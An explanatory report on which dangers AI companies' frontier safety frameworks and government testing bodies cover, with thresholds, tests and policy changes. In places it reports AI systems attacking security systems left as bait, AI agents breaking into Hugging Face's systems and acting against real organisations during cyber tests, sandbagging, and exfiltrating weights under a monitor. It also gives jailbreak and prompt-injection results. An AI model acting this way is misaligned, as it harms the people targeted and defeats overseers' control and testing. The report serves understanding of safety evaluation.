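# Which dangers AI companies and governments test for, and which they leave out

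## What is a risk category, and what happens when a danger is put on the list?

AI companies and some governments test the most capable AI models, called frontier models, for a small number of severe dangers. A risk category is an area of danger, such as cyberattack, that a company's policy, a law or a government testing body singles out. Three categories appear on most lists and make up the short list: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and autonomy, which covers AI systems that automate AI research, copy themselves or escape human control. Many documents widen the weapons category to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Other dangers, such as persuasion and unlawful discrimination, appear on only a few lists.

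The companies keep their lists in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents that state which severe risks a company tests its strongest models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

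The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now governs part of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to set measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI (2026) responded with a separate document explaining how its practices align with both, and kept its older framework as the foundation.

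Governments do much of their own testing through AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models. The term here includes institutes that have changed their names. In 2025, Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Institute staff examine models, often before release and by agreement with the developer, and share what they find with the company and their own government. The institutes test and advise but don't license models. Under the companies' frameworks, the company decides whether to release a model.

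### The chain from danger to decision

When a company puts a danger on the list, it commits to a sequence of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, gave an early outline of this sequence in its brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The work starts with a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to a specific harm. Specialists ask who would do the damage, what stops that person today, and whether a model could remove the obstacle. Testers then run evaluations to find out whether a given model has the abilities described in the threat model.

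The company compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. If a model crosses the threshold, it needs those safeguards before it is released. They are typically security against theft of the model and barriers against misuse by its users. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If they are not, the company is supposed to hold back the release, and under some frameworks it must also stop developing the model.

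The threshold is a proxy for risk, meaning how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt. Companies want to know the risk, but it is very hard to estimate in advance, and ability is easier to test. Not every company's framework includes every step of this process. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

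### One category worked through: biological and chemical weapons at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three "tracked categories", the company's term for risks with binding thresholds: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A danger must meet five criteria, including severity, before OpenAI will track it.

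The threat model for biology involves two kinds of attacker. The first is a novice who wants to make a known agent but lacks the skill. OpenAI suspects that this person's main obstacle is laboratory work, especially working out why an experiment failed and acquiring the knowledge that experienced scientists rarely write down. The second is an expert who wants to create a new pathogen, and whose obstacles include inventing and designing it.

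Each attacker has a matching threshold. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". To judge whether assistance is "counterfactual", OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with the same novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The threshold therefore concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. Because the baseline stays fixed at 2021, a new model cannot fall below the threshold merely because last year's models were nearly as helpful.

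A model meets the Critical threshold if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also meets the threshold if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention".

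High and Critical carry different duties. At High, OpenAI must secure the model to a specified standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. It can justify those safeguards by arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring catches misusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it plans no release. It had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at that level, so it would have to halt further development until it did.

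OpenAI staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. If a competitor releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

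### The thresholds in use

Fortune (2025) reported in July that ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, was the first that OpenAI had classed as High for biology. In the system card, a report on the product's tests published at launch, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Experts who tried it thought it could speed up people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway, reasoning that earlier models had come close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could push a model past it even if no single one looked important.

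By September 2026 the tests were more formal. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time, OpenAI ran four automated tests of the obstacle thought to hold novices back, each with a pass mark based on how human experts performed. Models trained to refuse dangerous questions can look less able than they are, so the company also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

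| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI read this as three results out of four above the line and treated the model as High. The tacit-knowledge result is above the line only if refusals count as correct, and OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. The High rating is therefore a precaution, as it was for ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with human participants might still change it.

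Four other tests addressed the expert's threshold. In one, the model had to predict which bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of which mammals, using unpublished experimental data. Astra fell short on all four, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards and did not apply the Critical ones. OpenAI said the pass marks for three of the tests were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

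OpenAI has also applied the Critical level to cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, which was still in development, and it tightened safeguards before it had a firm finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown in Astra's release. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

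OpenAI delayed parts of the work and continued with smaller-scale training under stricter controls. How closely this matched the 2025 instruction to halt is debatable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the company for not specifying how it would respond to Critical findings. The category was also not the only cause of delay. The company attributed a two-week pause in some training to a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

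The episode also moved the checks earlier. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. A danger on the list can therefore delay a model during training, well before its release.

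### What absence from the list means

OpenAI took persuasion off its list of risk categories in April 2025. The company continued to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, to study how persuasive its models are, and to investigate influence operations. But its framework no longer set a level of persuasive ability that would count as too much. As a result, the framework no longer required OpenAI to test for persuasion before a launch, and no test result could make the launch conditional on better safeguards.

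Companies also do plenty of testing for dangers that are not on the list. For Astra, OpenAI published scores on how the model handles conversations about self-harm and whether it encourages emotional reliance in users under 18. A poor score might well lead the company to fix the problem or delay the release, but the Preparedness Framework would not require it to do either. Ordinary law also applies, since fraud committed with a chatbot's help is still fraud, but courts and regulators usually act after the harm is done.

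OpenAI also has research categories, which are dangers, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, that it studies without giving them binding thresholds of their own. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better measurements for these dangers, and it may later make them tracked categories. Some can already trigger additional requirements. If a model is rated High in a tracked category and can also carry out a long attack without human direction, OpenAI must assess its safeguards against the model itself going wrong, as well as those against malicious users.

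### Capability, propensity and harm that builds up

Biological weapons suit this process because the danger comes from something a model can do, which testers can check before release. To estimate the most a model could do for an attacker, they can remove its tendency to refuse, give it better tools and let it try many times. One success is enough to show that the model has the ability, but OpenAI still treats each result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better method.

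A propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for it, such as deceiving its developers or breaking a restriction to finish a task. Pushing the model harder spoils the measurement, because the question is how it behaves unprompted, so testers have to set up temptations and watch. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the bait in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. The difference is real, but a clean record in a staged setting is weaker evidence than it looks if a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in the test does not establish that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

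A model's propensities can also distort the evidence about its capabilities. A model that tends to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would make capability tests misleading, and Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. OpenAI accordingly defines its research category for sandbagging as "ability and propensity". The EU code also puts capabilities first. As METR quotes it, signatories must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities.

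Harms that build up across society are the hardest to fit into a risk category. For example, millions of people might come to depend on chatbots for company, or voters might slowly stop trusting anything they read, without any single conversation being disastrous. The size of the harm depends on how many people use the product, what rival products do, and how schools, newspapers and election officials respond, and a company can reproduce very little of that in a laboratory before launch. OpenAI gave a similar reason for handling persuasion outside its risk categories, arguing that many of the challenges persuasion poses need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". A company can still set a threshold for an ability that contributes to such a harm, as Google DeepMind has done for harmful manipulation, its term for the dangerous end of persuasion. The test then measures how well one model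 can manipulate people, but not the combined effect of many models manipulating people a little every day.

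## What do the companies' frameworks cover, and how alike are they?

The companies largely agree on which dangers to name, but much less on how to define them. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, eleven include biological or chemical weapons, ten include cyberattacks, and six include both of these and automated AI research. Two companies that list the same danger may have different attackers in mind, or disagree about how many people would have to die before an attack counts. Some companies name a danger without setting any threshold for it.

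### Counting the categories

METR recorded what each company covered as of December 2025. In the table below, a framework counts as covering a danger if METR lists that danger, or an example of it, among those the company covers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, counts for biological weapons because it gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts as automated AI research because Microsoft's definition includes it. The last column gives the number of companies that also state a level at which they would act, even if they call that level illustrative or exploratory.

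| Category | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Cyberattack | 10 (11 with Cohere) | 7 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | 1 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | 0 |

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, is the uncertain case for cyberattack. Its framework covers "malware", which is a tool for cyberattacks, but groups it with child sexual exploitation under malicious use. METR describes the cyberattack category as attacks on targets such as critical infrastructure, so the better count is probably ten companies, leaving Cohere out.

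Cyberattack is also the danger that companies most often name without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic was still deciding whether it needed one. xAI relied on its basic policy that its models refuse harmful requests, because outside testers had found the models less able than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, had no capability thresholds for any danger.

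Biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research are the most common threat models, as METR says, but only half of the twelve frameworks include automated research. Agreement on autonomy looks wide only if the category also includes loss of control and self-replication, which brings the count to eight. The other four frameworks, from Meta, Cohere, NVIDIA and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, include none of these risks. Meta does, however, consider automated research when it tests for other dangers, on the grounds that it could make a model more capable of causing them.

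### What changed in 2026

Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison. The entries here for the other companies, except OpenAI, are as of December 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. It put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed more investigation. Anthropic promised to test for them and document the results, but did not set a threshold, and thought it might never need stronger safeguards because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It has no threshold for cyber, and none for nuclear or radiological weapons. The four that remain are:

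- Non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons. The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. People rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's main near-term concern is AI used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.
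- Automated research in key domains. The model can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

So Anthropic, which published the first framework, no longer covers the whole short list in its voluntary policy. Hacking skills like those that led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra would not by themselves put a model over any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic may still assess the danger, because the four are only a minimum for the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. In those reports, it must also explain how it chose the dangers to assess. Separate documents cover legal duties that go beyond the policy.

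Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still covers the five dangers METR recorded: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Its main addition is a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". So far Google has defined one such level for CBRN weapons and one for misalignment.

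The misalignment threshold concerns a model's ability to evade basic oversight (stealth) and to work out the circumstances in which it is running (situational awareness). A model reaches it if Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. As METR quotes it, the previous version of the framework had almost the same threshold and a higher one for models that could do this even while Google monitored their outputs. Google called both illustrative. Google has since dropped the higher threshold but now promises periodic risk assessments once a model reaches the lower one, so it is hard to say whether it has demoted the category.

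OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework in September 2026, when it classed Astra as Critical. It had also published a second framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with three tiers for each except manipulation, which has none. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing a model beforehand.

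Anthropic's and Google's revisions lower the count for cyberattack from ten to nine and raise the count for loss of control and related dangers from four to five. Including OpenAI's legal document would raise the count for loss of control to six and the count for persuasion to three, but still only one company would have a threshold for persuasion.

### Who gets the help, and how much harm counts

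Companies agree most about biological weapons, and most that set a threshold for them worry about attackers who are relative beginners. But the thresholds differ in who the attacker is, what the attacker has to achieve, and what the model's help is compared with.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
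| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Not stated |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Amazon, as quoted by METR | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon | Other public research and existing tools |

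Because of these differences, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. A model that could teach beginners to grow a pathogen but could not help them spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the beginner create the threat. It could stay below Amazon's, which requires that the beginner also deploy it. Google describes attackers by their resources, while the other three companies describe them by their knowledge, so a rich group with no scientists might fit Amazon's description but not Google's.

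The baseline against which a company compares its models matters more as time passes. Google's and OpenAI's baselines stay the same when rival models improve. Amazon compares its models with existing tools and gives internet search as an example. If it also counted other companies' chatbots, its threshold would become harder to cross every year, even as its models became more useful to an attacker.

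Companies disagree more about experts. In 2025, Anthropic's upper threshold concerned "moderately resourced state programs". The current one concerns a team that might have a few million dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. To reach this threshold, a model must let such a team design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one.

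Microsoft, as METR quotes it, rates a model High if it meaningfully helps someone with a PhD develop and deliver a novel CBRN threat. A model that helped experts but not novices develop and deliver a moderately dangerous new agent would therefore rate High at Microsoft. It would cross neither of OpenAI's thresholds, because it would not help novices, produce a "highly dangerous" threat or do the whole job itself.

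xAI's threshold measures something else entirely. The company built a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty. That measures how reliably the model refuses. A model with enough knowledge to design a pandemic virus could pass, provided that it usually declined to share it. The other companies try to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse, and then ask whether the safeguards are good enough.

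The companies also differ on how bad an attack must be to count. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while OpenAI's legal document includes incidents that kill more than 50 people. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's legal document but not under its Preparedness Framework, and would fall far short of Anthropic's standard for novel weapons.

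A category's name can be broader than the work behind it. OpenAI tracks a category called "Biological and Chemical", but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as its indicator for both, because biological weapons could do more damage. Its legal document has a CBRN category, but the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it cannot fully study the nuclear danger outside a classified setting, because much of the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon is classified. It also cites physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material.

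### Cyberattack can include fraud

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. Google's threshold is less specific, covering models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm at severe scale.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, put numbers in its version, which METR quotes. One sign of danger would be a model that made it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to break critical infrastructure or find zero-days (security flaws unknown to the software's maker). Another would be a model that gave a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. A tester could at least try to estimate those figures, which is harder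 with a phrase like "severe scale".

One of the three cyber outcomes in Meta's framework is widespread economic damage from automated scams, including "pig butchering", in which criminals befriend a victim over weeks or months before taking their money. None of the other cyber thresholds that METR quotes covers scams. These scams depend heavily on winning people's trust, so Meta's cyber category includes some of what other companies would call persuasion.

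### Autonomy is several different dangers

The thresholds for automated AI research range from a model that works as a good assistant to one that replaces a whole laboratory. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, relative to 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its current policy has no such early threshold, although Anthropic acknowledges that adding one may be sensible.

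Anthropic's present threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. By doubling, Anthropic means two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. OpenAI's Critical level sets a higher speed. The model must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

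Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could disagree about whether the same company had reached a dangerous level of AI-driven research. Suppose AI does a large share of the company's research, but progress in other inputs slows down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic revised its policy in July partly to settle this case, and decided that its pace test would not be met, because the test is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and a steady pace might never speed up. Google's acceleration threshold would not be met either, because it requires progress to be substantially faster than historical rates. But the company could be well past OpenAI's High level, which depends on how much AI helps researchers.

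Anthropic's category includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI research. For now, the company tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit the strengths of current models.

The companies group the remaining autonomy risks differently. Microsoft puts them in the same category as automated research. METR quotes Microsoft's framework as rating a model High if it can complete several days' worth of general work by itself, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Magic had a separate threshold for a model that could pay for copies of itself through cybercrime. OpenAI treats self-replication as a research category and covers loss of control in its legal document, where the tiers combine skill at long tasks with the ability to hide from monitors. OpenAI describes those tiers as exploratory,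 except where they concern self-improvement.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. The company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access and checking its work less, which a test of the model alone would not detect.

xAI measures loss of control mainly through honesty. It uses MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and it would release a model that lied less than half the time. This is a weak standard. A model could lie in four cases out of ten and pass, and a model that never lied under this kind of pressure might still resist being shut down.

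### The same threshold can carry different duties

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level for self-improvement as well as for weapons. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

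Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and has built, or is about to build, a model past its threshold for automated AI research. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic does not yet match their protections. It may pause in other circumstances but has not committed to it.

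Google takes competitors into account too. It may accept a release partly because similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, so one more would add little risk. Google recommends very strong protection against theft for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but says the whole field would have to adopt that protection. OpenAI also has a clause about competitors, so none of the three companies has made a promise wholly independent of what the others do.

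### The companies with different lists

Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks differ most from the short list. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure computer code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. It is the only one of the twelve that covers neither biological nor chemical weapons. NVIDIA's covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and "unlawful discrimination at-scale". NVIDIA assigns a model to a risk category based on its intended use as well as its capabilities and autonomy. METR describes both companies as concerned with risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophe.

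Neither company has capability thresholds, which makes sense for discrimination. Even a weak model can reject qualified job applicants because of their race in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, and the damage depends on how many employers rely on it. A threshold designed to detect new abilities would miss the problem, because models have been able to do this for years.

Persuasion fits a threshold somewhat better, but only Google has tried to set one. A model would reach Google's threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm at severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It recommends the same security against theft as for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, and sees little case for costlier protection because the harm would unfold more slowly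 and society could defend itself. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged the danger in a footnote but considered it too poorly understood to make a commitment about.

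## What do governments test for, and which risks do laws name?

Governments differ in which dangers they test for and which risks they name. Britain's AI safety institute studies more kinds of danger than any of the twelve company frameworks covers, including manipulation and slow damage to society. The American institute has a narrower remit, and the tests it published in 2026 measured hacking and general ability. The European Union's code of practice names four risks and California's law names three, while China's national framework lists dozens.

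Governments may not test for every danger on these lists. An institute can study a danger for years without publishing anything about it, and a law can name a danger that no government body tests for.

### Britain's institute studies the widest range

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which dates from 2025, sets out six areas of risk:

- Cyber misuse: people using AI to attack computer systems.
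- Dual-use science: scientific skill that could also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.
- Criminal misuse: AI's help with other crimes.
- Autonomous systems: AI that escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight.
- Societal resilience: risks that emerge as businesses, public services and individuals come to rely on AI.
- Human influence: AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people, or steers them without their noticing.

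The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands and that people could use it to undermine trust in society. The government changed the name in February 2025 to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

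The retreat from social questions implied by the new name is only partial. Bias was dropped, and concentrated power has no research area of its own, but societal resilience was added as an activity in 2025 and human influence remained.

The UK AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated hacking tests by the time it wrote the agenda, some of which require professional skills. Automated tests tend to miss what a sophisticated attacker could get a model to do, so specialists in hacking and AI also test the model by hand to find the upper limit of its abilities. The institute publishes some of the results. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. The tests can also be dangerous. The institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and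 organisations.

The agenda withholds the details of the work on dual-use science, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing, includes some results on chemistry and biology.

For autonomy, the agenda describes 50 tasks that cover the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model must smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing an ordinary job as another model watches for suspicious behaviour. The institute published this work in 2025 as RepliBench. The institute also plans to measure models' tendencies, such as whether they try to preserve themselves or subvert the controls on them.

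The criminal misuse tests are simpler. The institute sends models a large set of requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors, and a second model grades each answer as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. This measures whether a model will help, but not how useful that help would be to a criminal. The institute acknowledges that the early tests covered only single exchanges in text. Most embezzlement would fall far below the levels of harm in the companies' frameworks, so their risk categories don't cover this danger, although the institute tests for it.

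The human influence team mostly runs laboratory studies with human volunteers. It studies deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and subtle influence for commercial or political ends. In one study, a detective questions another player to work out that player's gender. The other player is told to either tell the truth or deceive, and a person or a chatbot can play either the detective or the player being questioned. The institute considers this kind of deception a step toward loss of control, so the team's work also serves a category on the short list. The team has published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and large experiments on political persuasion.

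The institute's societal resilience team studies society instead of models. It collects data on how people and organisations use AI, and conducts interviews, case studies and field observation. Its subjects include overreliance on AI, job losses that threaten economic stability, and markets destabilised by many AI agents trading or communicating with one another. This research could warn ministers that a problem is growing, but it produces no score that a company could check before launching a model.

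The UK AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before release.

### The American center has a shorter list and publishes less of its work

On June 3, 2025, the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention loss of control, and it mentions influence on people's beliefs only as "malign foreign influence" from the AI systems of America's adversaries. An American chatbot that manipulated Americans would therefore fall outside that part of the remit. The words "such as" allow for other risks, and the center is also meant to look for backdoors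 and other covert behaviour in foreign systems.

CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, and other agencies handle the classified ones. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring these agencies together. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Its subjects included biology, chemistry, hacking, nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. This list is longer than CAISI's own, but every subject on it concerns national security.

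The center's published evaluations since the change of name have concentrated on Chinese models, with American ones for comparison.

| Model | Published or tested | What the evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | General ability, hacking, cost, resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks, Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics, censorship |
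| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost |
| Kimi K3, with the British institute | July 2026 | Hacking |

CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but none of the four evaluations lists them as a subject. The science questions in the V4 test come from benchmarks of general scientific reasoning, and a good score on those is weak evidence about whether a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. CAISI's predecessor did publish biology results in late 2024, when it and the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI may well have continued that work in private.

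The 2025 tests of DeepSeek were the broadest. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This last test comes closest to testing for manipulation, but it doesn't measure whether the propaganda persuades anyone.

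CAISI (2026) later left that test out of its published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to the commerce secretary. He objected that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on content manipulation, even though the president's AI Action Plan had directed it to study the subject and publish as appropriate.

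In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the reports with Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out on July 23, but in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House.

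Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the center was still testing frontier models, with about $15 million in funding for the year. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The difference shows up in the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is a rough measure, because companies decide what goes into those reports, but it is one of the few that outsiders can check.

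### The White House framework is about hacking, as far as anyone outside can tell

An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave much of American testing to other agencies. As McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. This process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

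The White House announced in August that it had met the deadline, but did not publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to see it. Officials reviewed the draft in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public.

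Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a company could train its models on published ones, but it is harder to see why the list of dangers should be secret too. If the agencies follow the order as written, hacking ability alone decides which models the framework covers. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might then never qualify for early review. The unpublished framework could address this gap, but nobody outside the process can check.

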